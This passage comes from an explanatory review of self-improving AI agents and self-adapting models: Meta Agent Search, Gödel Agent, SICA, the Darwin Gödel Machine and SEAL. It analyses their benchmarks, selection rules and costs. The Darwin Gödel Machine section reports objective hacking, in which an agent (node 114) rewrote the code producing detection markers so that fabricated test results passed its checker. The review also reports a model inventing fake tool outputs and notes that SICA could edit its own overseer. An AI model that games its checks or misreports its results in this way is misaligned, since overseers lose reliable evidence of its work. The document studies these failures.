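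GPT-4 powered the meta agent, while the agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds on each benchmark, Hu and colleagues tested the best agents on separate questions. These agents scored 53.4% in mathematics, against 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent, and 79.4 out of 100 in reading comprehension, against 65.8. Gains on general knowledge and graduate-level science were only three to four points, about the size of the margins of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of these questions required knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked and a better scaffold could not supply.

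They also tried the agents with other models on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. With GPT-3.5, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the puzzles and the best hand-designed one solved 8.0%. With Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, the figures were 48.3% and 39.3%. The discovered agents kept their advantage, but changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the scaffold.

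The meta agent's model, instructions and search method were fixed. The agents it designed never became the designer, so a better design did not improve the next search. By the definition used here, the meta agent modifies other agents but not itself. Hu and colleagues left improving the meta agent to future work.

### An agent that alters its code while running

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, made the design process editable as well. They took the name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but their agent relies on measured scores rather than proofs.

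A program normally has to restart before changes to its files take effect, but Python lets a running program replace one of its own functions in memory (monkey patching), so that the next call uses the new code. Gödel Agent starts with four basic actions: read its own code, test its current method of solving tasks, change the code, and call the improvement function again. That last call starts another round with the code as it then stands.

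Yin and colleagues express the difference from a fixed meta agent in two equations. Let π be the agent's way of solving tasks, I the procedure that improves it, r the latest score and g the goal. With a fixed procedure,

new π = I(π, r)

In Gödel Agent, the procedure also rewrites itself:

(new π, new I) = I(π, I, r, g)

For a fair comparison with Meta Agent Search, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the changes and GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on the mathematics benchmark, against 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, and led by 1.5 points or less on the other three. Running all four benchmarks cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

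In a version without restrictions, the mathematics score rose to 90.6%, mostly because the agent began sending some questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. That may be useful to an operator, but it is weak evidence of the agent's skill in designing agents.

The agent made a more inventive change in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve how it used the language model, the agent stopped using the model and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

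Self-editing was also risky. In 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark, performance fell temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with. In addition, 4% of runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. The agent could often recover from other mistakes by reading the error message or returning to an earlier version. When Yin and colleagues removed the error-handling tool, the mathematics score dropped from 64.2% to 49.4%.

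The system could edit its task-solving code and its improvement code, but not its goal or the language models' weights. Yin and colleagues suggested that a later version might fine-tune its own model.

### A coding agent that edits its own codebase

The first three systems worked mainly on puzzles, exam questions and short algorithms. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to an agent that could do general software work. In their system, SICA, the same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own Python codebase, without a separate meta agent. A better file-editing tool might therefore also help it make its next change.

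In each round, a program tests the current agent on several benchmarks and stores the results. The best agent so far then becomes the parent. It reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code to produce a child agent. This editing step could take about an hour.

"Best" depends on a formula that combines success, cost and time on each problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

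Cost and time count only up to their limits of $10 and 300 seconds, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its U. For example, an agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. The formula can reward giving up. An agent that quits at once and spends nothing gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem just within both limits.

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. One benchmark was a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as human-validated. The first agent solved 17% of the sample, and the best later version solved 53%. The agent began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote one that changed selected lines. It later added a tool for finding where a name is defined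 in a large codebase.

The rise from 17% to 53% probably overstates the improvement in programming skill. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit lowered the first agent's score and that much of the early gain came from faster editing. Scores also varied widely between rounds, from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the highest of 16 scores is likely to include some luck. The system also used scores on these tasks to help choose the parent agents, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such reuse can make adaptation to a test look like general progress.

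These figures also do not show that better agents were better at editing. Measuring that would require a second run in which the original agent made all the changes.

The agent could edit almost everything in its codebase, including the prompts, the tools and the oversight system. It could therefore rewrite its own overseer, a second language-model process in that system that checked the agent every 30 seconds by default and could cancel its work. People could also follow each step on a web page. The models' weights stayed fixed, and Robeyns and colleagues expected greater risks from a system that also changed its weights.

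### The limits of a frozen model

SICA made little progress on benchmarks of hard mathematics and science questions. On its own, o3-mini, one of the models SICA used, scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, while the initial agent averaged 76%. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and some of the agent's added reasoning steps may have interrupted the model's own reasoning.

Later work found a similar limit. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Tailin Zhou (2026) let a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four games of moderate difficulty, but did not rise in a game beyond the model's ability.

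The scores from 2023 to 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. By February 2026, the top result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). The English version, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is "increasingly contaminated".

### Why building on the best or latest version can get stuck

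STOP and Gödel Agent build on their latest version, and SICA builds on its best. Both rules can bring progress to a halt.

Suppose a coding agent repairs 40% of the bugs in a test. One change makes it record the output of every command, which slows it down and reduces its score to 36%. A second change would use those records to diagnose failures and raise the score to 55%, but it is useless without the first. If the system always builds on the best version, it returns to the agent that scored 40% and never adds the second change to the first. It can then reach 55% only if it makes both changes at once.

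A system that builds on the latest version would keep the first change and might find the second, but it would also keep changes that damage its ability to improve. This happened in some of the GPT-3.5 runs in STOP, where the system selected an improver that returned every program unchanged, so every later round produced the same improver. STOP kept only one improver at a time, so it had no other version to continue from.

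A high score on tasks is also an imperfect guide to which agent should make the next change. Zelikman and colleagues observe that an improver that is better at other tasks may be no better at improving itself. In SICA, early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so if the agent began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, it tended to produce variations on it. Failed versions stayed in the records as examples of what to avoid, but only the best agent made the next change.

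Meta Agent Search gives some evidence that weaker versions are worth keeping. Its best ARC agent used an elaborate feedback system that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those ideas had not scored well at first, but the meta agent could still find them in the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which followed SICA in May 2025, applied this lesson to self-modifying agents by letting lower-scoring versions become parents too.

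## The Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025): an archive of self-modified coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a system in which coding agents write modified versions of themselves. It starts with one simple agent, tests each new version on programming tasks, and stores every version that can still edit code. Any stored version can become the parent of a later one. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in May 2025. Three of them, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, had designed Meta Agent Search the year before.

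*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes the DGM as an attempt to build Schmidhuber's machine without its proofs. The DGM makes a change and then measures the result, which is far easier than proving beforehand that the change will help. But a system that builds only on its best or latest version can get stuck, so the DGM maintains many lines of descent at once, an idea borrowed from Darwinian evolution.

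### One iteration

The initial agent is deliberately simple. It has a frozen model, a single prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other displays files and can edit them only by replacing the whole file.

At the start of each iteration, a fixed program chooses a parent agent at random from the archive, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for something to improve. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. Its prompt contains the parent's source code and the full record of a task that the parent failed: the bug report, the log of the parent's actions, its attempted repair, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. o1 has to propose one improvement that would help with any codebase, not a fix for a particular bug. It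 writes up the idea as a feature request that a software engineer could carry out.

The parent receives the request like any other programming task, except that the code it must change is its own. Its edits produce a child agent, while the parent stays in the archive unchanged. In one iteration, the edits added a command that replaces one exact piece of text with another, so the agent no longer had to write out a whole file to change a line. If the text is missing or occurs more than once, the command returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

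The system then tests the child in stages to save money, because running one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost about $350. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI, a repair counts only if it passes hidden tests for the fault and others that check that the rest of the program still works. A child first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200.

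Finally, the program adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if its score is well below its parent's. Otherwise it discards the child, which could not serve as a parent. In the SWE-bench experiment, the program kept 41 of the 80 children (51.3%).

### How the program chooses a parent

For an agent that has score α, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and n working children, the program calculates a weight:

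w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor is close to 0 for weak agents, exactly 0.5 for an agent that solves half the tasks, and close to 1 for strong ones. The second factor falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first working child, then to 1/3 after the second, and so on. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, since the tests could not measure any further improvement.

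Suppose the archive contains only two agents. Agent A scores 0.5 and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. Agent B scores 0.2 and has no children, so its weight is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. The program draws A 68% of the time and B 32%. If A had no children either, the program would draw it 91% of the time. SICA would choose A every time because it built on its best agent.

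The formula also deals with the trap described earlier, in which a useful first change lowers an agent's score from 40% to 36%. Once the 40% agent has this child, its weight drops from 0.27 to 0.13, while the child's weight is 0.20. If these are the only two agents, the program picks the weaker child 60% of the time, which gives it a chance to find the second change that raises the score to 55%.

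Only working children count towards n, so an agent whose children all break keeps its full weight. The program may keep selecting it for a long time without producing a working child.

### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the initial agent scored 20.0% and the best agent scored 50.0%. OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same model. It was then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

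The other benchmark, Polyglot, consists mostly of exercises in which the agent writes one file from scratch, in languages such as C++, Java, Python and Rust. The agents used o3-mini for these exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the changes to the agents. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better measure of improvement because it includes many tasks that played no part in the search. It also put the agent well ahead of Aider, a popular coding agent that people had been improving and testing on Polyglot for over a year.

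The best SWE-bench agent differed from the initial one in several ways. Its ancestors had added code to:

- display selected lines of a file;
- replace an exact piece of text instead of the whole file;
- reject a repair that is empty or changes only test files, and try again;
- summarise the older part of a conversation that has become too long for the model, keeping the last two messages intact;
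- write several candidate repairs and ask a model to choose the best;
- use information about earlier attempts when making the next one.

A human engineer might well have thought of any of these, and SICA had also replaced its whole-file editor early on. The difficulty lay partly in implementation, because different versions of the same idea can perform very differently. Zhang and colleagues compare two children that both tried to provide finer editing. One added separate modes for editing lines and smaller units of text, with a check on the surrounding context. The other, node 24 in the archive, added the text-replacement command and became the ancestor of many later improvements.

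In the line that led to the best agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A system that built only on its best version would have abandoned the line at either point.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350, or roughly $14,000 for 41 agents, so tests probably accounted for most of the total. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost only $5.

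### Testing the archive and the self-editing separately

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison that was missing from the SICA experiments, by running a version in which the initial agent makes every change. They also ran two versions that chose parents differently:

| Version | Who makes the changes | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
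| Greedy choice | The parent | Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | The initial agent | Any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with no archive made almost no progress. A poor change made the next change harder, and there was no earlier agent to return to. The version with a fixed modifier, which resembles Meta Agent Search, and the greedy version, which resembles SICA, both improved considerably but ended about ten points behind the full DGM on each benchmark.

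The share of children that could still edit code is a more direct measure of editing skill. On SWE-bench, it was 32.5% with the fixed modifier and 51.3% in the full DGM. This suggests that later agents had become more reliable at changing their own code, though they were also working on different parents. Agents in the version with no archive also edited themselves, but only 32.5% of their children worked, so self-editing did not help without a good choice of parents.

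Each version ran for 80 iterations, but the full DGM cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that the runs with a fixed modifier or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Part of this difference may have arisen because the full DGM succeeded, since better agents were given more tests and often cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that an expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheap one that stops improving. Their argument would be more convincing if they had spent another $12,000 on each of the cheaper versions and shown that those versions still fell behind.

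Chance may also explain some of the gap. If two agents score 50% and 39% on 200 tasks each, the difference has a standard error of about five points. On Polyglot, the full DGM beat the greedy version by four tasks out of 50. The full system came first on both benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Still, the evidence that keeping an archive helps is much stronger than the evidence that this selection formula works better than simply choosing the best agent.

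### The same agents with other models and tasks

An agent may improve only because its scaffold fits the quirks of one model. Zhang and colleagues checked this by replacing the model in both the initial agent and the best one:

| Benchmark | Replacement model | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (200 tasks) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench (200 tasks) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
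| Polyglot (full) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot (full) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent clearly passes this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, did no better than its predecessor in the initial scaffold but solved three times as many tasks in the improved one. The crude file editor may have limited both models.

The Polyglot results are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues count these gains of little more than one point as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but such small differences could easily be noise. The first column is more informative. With o3-mini, 80 iterations of self-modification had raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 30.7%, while the unmodified initial agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the model raised the score slightly more than the whole search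 did, and the discovered scaffold added very little after that change.

Each agent was also tested on the other's benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent benefited less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against 20.0% for the initial agent. In a separate run, the DGM used only Polyglot's Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one developed on all the languages. The improvements were evidently useful beyond the tasks that produced them, though learning to edit several files in a large project helped more with small exercises than small exercises helped with large projects.

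### What the agents could not change

The DGM's agents could edit their prompts, tools and control logic, but not their models' weights. They also had no access to the rules for the archive, the formula for choosing parents, or the benchmarks and tests. The published code keeps this outer loop in a separate file from the coding agent. When Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as modifying "its own code", they mean the agent's code and explicitly exclude the outer loop.

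The diagnosis step was also fixed. In the paper's main description, each parent analyses its own logs and proposes its next feature, but in the experiments o1 did this using a human-written prompt. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor with an editable improvement procedure, describes this step as a bottleneck.

The agents could therefore change one part of the improvement procedure, the way the system carries out edits. An agent that gains a better editor uses it for its next self-modification. The system's methods for suggesting, testing, selecting and keeping edits stay the same.

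Zhang and colleagues say they kept the outer loop fixed to limit computation. To compare two selection formulas, the system would have to run a long search with each, and the computation required might grow exponentially. The loop is ordinary code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it, and they suggest this for future work.

### Safeguards and human oversight

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from altering the host computer, and set a strict time limit on each run. Network access was limited. Agents could use the shell tool to install common software packages from a local copy, but were told in its description that they had no internet access. The researchers monitored the scores and code changes, and the archive recorded which agent had produced each change. They did not use the resulting agents for real software work, and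 they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

Anyone else who runs the system has to provide some of this protection themselves. The public code repository for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a warning that the program executes untrusted, model-written code, which "may still behave destructively" even if overt malice is very unlikely.

The paper's abstract lists human oversight among the precautions, and the announcement, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says that all changes and tests took place under human supervision. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that the system evaluates its proposed changes "without any human intervention". These statements are compatible if oversight means that people watched the run and could inspect its record. Nobody had to approve a change before the modified agent ran, entered the archive or became a parent. The operator controlled the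 run through rules written beforehand, the limits of the sandbox and the ability to end the run.

A traceable record helps people find a bad change, but it does not stop the system from building on that change before anyone reads the record. One DGM experiment produced such a change.

### An agent that removed the markers used to check it

When a conversation had become very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool request and its result instead of making a real request. In one log, this text showed six tests of a database command passing in 0.001 seconds, though none of them had run. Sakana AI notes that such text became part of the model's context, so the agent then proceeded as if its code had passed the tests.

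Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to eliminate this fault, a form of hallucination. They ran 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. They considered three enough because a model that fabricated tool use in one task was likely to do so in others.

To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. The model saw these markers in its context, so when it invented a tool call, it tended to copy them into its own text. A checking program searched the model's text for markers, and any it found there meant the model had imitated a tool call without making one.

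Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent earned up to 1 point for a log without detected hallucinations, and only then could it earn up to 1 more for using tools in all its calls to Claude. For example, an agent that scored 2 on two tasks and 1 on the third would average 1.67. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while they edited themselves, because objective hacking had been more frequent when the agents could see them. They also instructed the agents not to change the markers.

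Node 96, one of two agents that stood out, scored 1.67, the second-highest result, through changes that addressed the fault. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use, which made fabricated calls easier to recognise. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's output when no tool had run. Such deletions could keep a false result from misleading the agent in later steps, though they did not necessarily make the model fabricate less.

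Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the code that wrote the markers with code that recorded the same information in a different format. The checker still searched for the old markers, but the model no longer had any to copy, so its text could contain an invented test result and still pass. Node 114 was the best agent in the archive by the measure that guided the search, although it had not solved the problem.

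Zhang and colleagues classify this as objective hacking, and Sakana AI calls it an attempt to cheat. The reason for the change is unclear from the code. A comment beside it describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which is how a programmer who had forgotten the instruction might describe routine tidying. Whether the model intended to cheat matters for judging it, but the search rewarded the change regardless.

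People discovered what had happened by reading the record of changes. Sakana AI presents this as a success for traceability, and it was one for a short change to a single file. Reading the record would be harder to rely on in a run with thousands of agents, or after many later changes had built on the faulty one.

A self-improving agent can become only as good as the test that scores it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a test that never changes leaves the DGM and its successors open to reward hacking, and to scores so high that they no longer distinguish between agents. In the case of node 114, however, the more immediate fault was the location of the markers. The agent could not reach the checking functions, but it could edit the code that produced the evidence they depended on. A new checker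 relying on the same evidence would have had the same weakness.

### Doubts about the scores

The tests covered few tasks, and those tasks had limited variety. The 200 SWE-bench tasks in the longest test came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation generator Sphinx, and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. Zhang and colleagues reply that they drew the 50 second-stage tasks from a small set designed to represent the whole benchmark, and that SWE-bench and Polyglot pose very different problems. They agree that more benchmarks would strengthen the evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes the rise to 50.0% as a result on a "staged SWE-bench subset", which is a fairer label than a plain SWE-bench score.

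Zhang and colleagues repeated few of their experiments. They ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the improvement on that benchmark was not the result of a single lucky run. They report no similar repeats for SWE-bench, where each would have cost another $22,000, or for the versions of the DGM with a part removed.

A more serious objection is that information about the hidden tests could have reached the agents indirectly. The agents had no access to the tests while solving tasks, but o1 did when it diagnosed failures, and o1's suggestions shaped the next agents. In the worst case, a suggestion could have led to code that contained the answer to a particular task.

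Zhang and colleagues answer that they read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. They also point to the gains on other models and benchmarks. The second argument is stronger, because answers to Django bugs would be useless for Polyglot exercises, where the SWE-bench agent doubled the initial score. But the gains don't rule out that o1, over 80 iterations, steered the agents towards habits that suit SWE-bench's style of test. A final score on tasks kept entirely out of the search would have settled this.

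OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests reject correct repairs, for example because they require a function name that the task never mentioned. When o1 diagnosed the agent's failures, it may therefore have sometimes looked for a mistake in a correct repair.

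OpenAI also found that newer models from several companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory, including the original programmers' repairs. All four tasks OpenAI gives as examples are among the DGM's 200 tasks. The audit did not cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unknown whether that model had been trained on the answers. If it had, the initial agent would have had the same advantage as the later ones, so this problem casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%.

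### How much depends on the model

SWE-bench Verified is no longer very useful for measuring the best agents. As of September 2026, the top score on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum. Training on published answers may account for some of these scores.

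The winning scaffold was even simpler than the DGM's starting scaffold. It gives the model a shell but no separate file editor, and each task cost about $1.29. More elaborate scaffolds do not necessarily help current models on these tasks. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved 82.6% with the simple scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. In 2025, by contrast, the DGM's improved scaffold had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. Many of the DGM's discoveries seem to have compensated for weaknesses that later models do not have.

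Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that better models can make simpler scaffolds sufficient on existing benchmarks, but argue that a model cannot take over everything a scaffold does, and that harder tasks will still require external memory, advanced tools, parallel work and independent checks of results. This is plausible at least for memory, which a frozen model lacks. But the DGM experiments do not test the claim, because both benchmarks consist of short, separate tasks.

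A better model could also make the search more productive, since the same kind of model writes the changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high cost of their run partly to the models, which still reasoned less well than expert engineers. They propose that a later version should be able to rewrite its own training script to update its underlying model. They left this out of the DGM because training a foundation model takes a lot of computation and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

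## SEAL (June 2025): a language model that writes its own training data

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, is a training method from MIT in which a language model writes the text used to update its own weights. The agents described so far, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, used frozen models and changed only the software around them. In the paper of the same name, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten version is easier to learn.

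A model can answer questions about a new document while the document is in its prompt, but it keeps nothing afterwards. Fine-tuning can make the knowledge last, although training directly on a short document teaches a model surprisingly little. SEAL therefore has the model restate the document, then trains it on the restatements. Zweiger and colleagues call this text a self-edit, and it can also contain training settings, such as the size of each training step.

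### Two loops, one inside the other

Each task in SEAL has a context C, such as a passage, and a test τ, such as a set of questions about the passage. The inner loop tries out a self-edit:

1. The model reads C and writes a self-edit, SE.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on SE, which changes the copy's weights from θ to θ′.
3. The copy takes the test τ, and a program records its score.

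The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. It collects the ones that led to good scores and fine-tunes the model to write similar ones for similar contexts. The inner loop then starts again with the new model.

SEAL therefore trains on each successful self-edit twice. In the inner loop, a temporary copy of the model learns the facts in the self-edit. In the outer loop, the model itself learns to write similar text when given a passage.

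Fine-tuning all seven billion weights of a model hundreds of times would be slow, so SEAL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores the earlier model. For a weight matrix W, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix contains 16 million numbers. SEAL's setting for single passages gives B 32 columns and A 32 rows, so B and A together would contain 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

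### One passage, from text to test

Take an invented passage: "A flood destroyed the ferry landing at Harrow in 1927. Four years later, the town opened a bridge by the engineer Ada Lindqvist." The model receives it with a request to list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". It might write:

- The bridge at Harrow opened in 1931.
- Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow bridge.
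- Harrow had a ferry landing before it had this bridge.
- Nobody could cross the river at Harrow between 1927 and 1931.

The last line doesn't follow, since the ferry may have used another landing. SEAL doesn't check whether an implication is true, so a false line counts against a self-edit only if it leads to wrong answers in the test.

A program splits the list into separate training texts at the line breaks, adds the original passage, and trains a new LoRA add-on for ten passes over them. *Agentic-TTT* (2026), which includes a version of this set-up, also puts the passage's title at the start of each text. This is a sensible precaution because some lines, such as "It opened in 1931", don't name their subject.

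The updated copy then answers questions such as "When did the bridge at Harrow open?" without the passage in its prompt. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the researchers run the training and test three times for each one to reduce the effect of chance. If the passage has five questions, each self-edit is scored on 15 answers. If the five self-edits lead to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 correct answers, the outer loop keeps the one with 9. After 50 passages, it fine-tunes the model to write each of the 50 winning self-edits in response to its passage. This completes one round, and the main experiment had two.

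### The reward and the choice of ReST-EM

The outer loop tries to maximise the average reward over tasks and over the self-edits that the model writes for them:

E over (C, τ) [ E over SE ~ model_θ(C) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ] ]

The reward r is 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise. For passages, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter version that rewards only the best of the five self-edits.

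Unusually for reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's current weights, θ. A list of facts that helps the current model may not help a later version that has already learned them. Because scores from earlier versions can become misleading, SEAL always samples self-edits from the current model and tests them on copies of it.

The researchers first tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, but training was unstable. They then chose a simpler method, ReST-EM, which repeatedly samples a batch of outputs, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on the successful ones.

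The mathematical case for it is short. Let the loss be the negative of the average reward. For N contexts with M self-edits each, its gradient is approximately

−(1/NM) × Σ r_ij ∇ log p_θ(SE_ij | C_i)

where p_θ(SE_ij | C_i) is the probability that the model writes self-edit j for context i. Every term with a reward of 0 disappears, and the remaining terms are those of ordinary fine-tuning on the successful self-edits. With 50 passages and five self-edits each, 250 terms reduce to 50. The formula is an approximation because it treats each reward as a fixed number, although the reward really depends on θ.

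ReST-EM discards bad self-edits instead of training the model to avoid them. This keeps training simple, but the model learns nothing from 200 of its 250 attempts.

### Learning facts from passages

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 passages not used in the earlier training. In one test, the model studied a single passage and answered questions about it. In the other, it studied all 200 passages in one training run, with five self-edits for each.

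| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The clearest result is that restating a passage helps. Training on the original text alone added 0.8 points, while training with implications the model wrote before reinforcement learning added seven. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then added another 7.3 points in the single-passage test. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, and Zweiger and colleagues suspect that the model had quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts.

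The comparison with GPT-4.1 attracted attention because GPT-4.1 is a much larger model. In the single-passage test, SEAL led by 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 also had no practice at this task, while SEAL had learned from 500 scored attempts. The experiment is good evidence that practice made Qwen better at writing its own study material, but weak evidence that this material was better than GPT-4.1's.

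SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 was larger with 200 passages in the first version of the paper, but later results may have reversed it. The team released an expanded version, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a secondary summary, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data in the 200-passage test, apparently from the expanded version. Both scores are higher than in the first version, and SEAL is slightly behind.

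Even 47.0% is modest for questions about a short text. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the base model could fully understand its passages when they were in the prompt. An operator who can include the passage with every question has little reason to use SEAL. It is more useful for texts that are too numerous or too long to include each time.

### The effect of the prompt

Reinforcement learning tended to make the self-edits longer and more detailed, so Zweiger and colleagues checked whether a different request would have the same effect. They tried five prompts in the single-passage test:

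| Request to the model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the model for a "long list" raised accuracy by 9.6 points without any reinforcement learning, while two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt raised it by 7.3. Much of SEAL's headline gain may therefore come from the model writing more.

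But training also raised scores with the better prompts. Four of the prompts gained roughly 6 to 11 points, while the "long list" prompt gained only 2.5 points over the two rounds, although Zweiger and colleagues report a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points in every case. The highest score, 55.6%, required both a good human-written prompt and reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 received only the basic request for implications, so the main comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with the request to rewrite.

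Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's two lead researchers, told VentureBeat that the gains after only a few training steps made him hopeful that more computation would improve results further. The second round gives limited support for this, since scores rose 0.3 points with the "rewrite" prompt but fell 0.6 with the "long list" prompt. Pari also pointed to experiments in the expanded paper in which larger models wrote more useful self-edits.

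### Choosing training settings for puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a set of rule-finding puzzles also used to test Meta Agent Search. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about one billion weights, solved none of the selected puzzles from their examples alone.

Test-time training, an existing technique, briefly fine-tunes a model on a puzzle's examples and altered copies of them, such as rotated or flipped grids, before the model answers. Here, the self-edit is a short list of settings for this process. The model chooses which of four groups of altered copies to include and whether to train on all of the text or only on the answers. It also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the number of passes over the data. Existing code then produces the copies, so the model doesn't write any of the training data itself.

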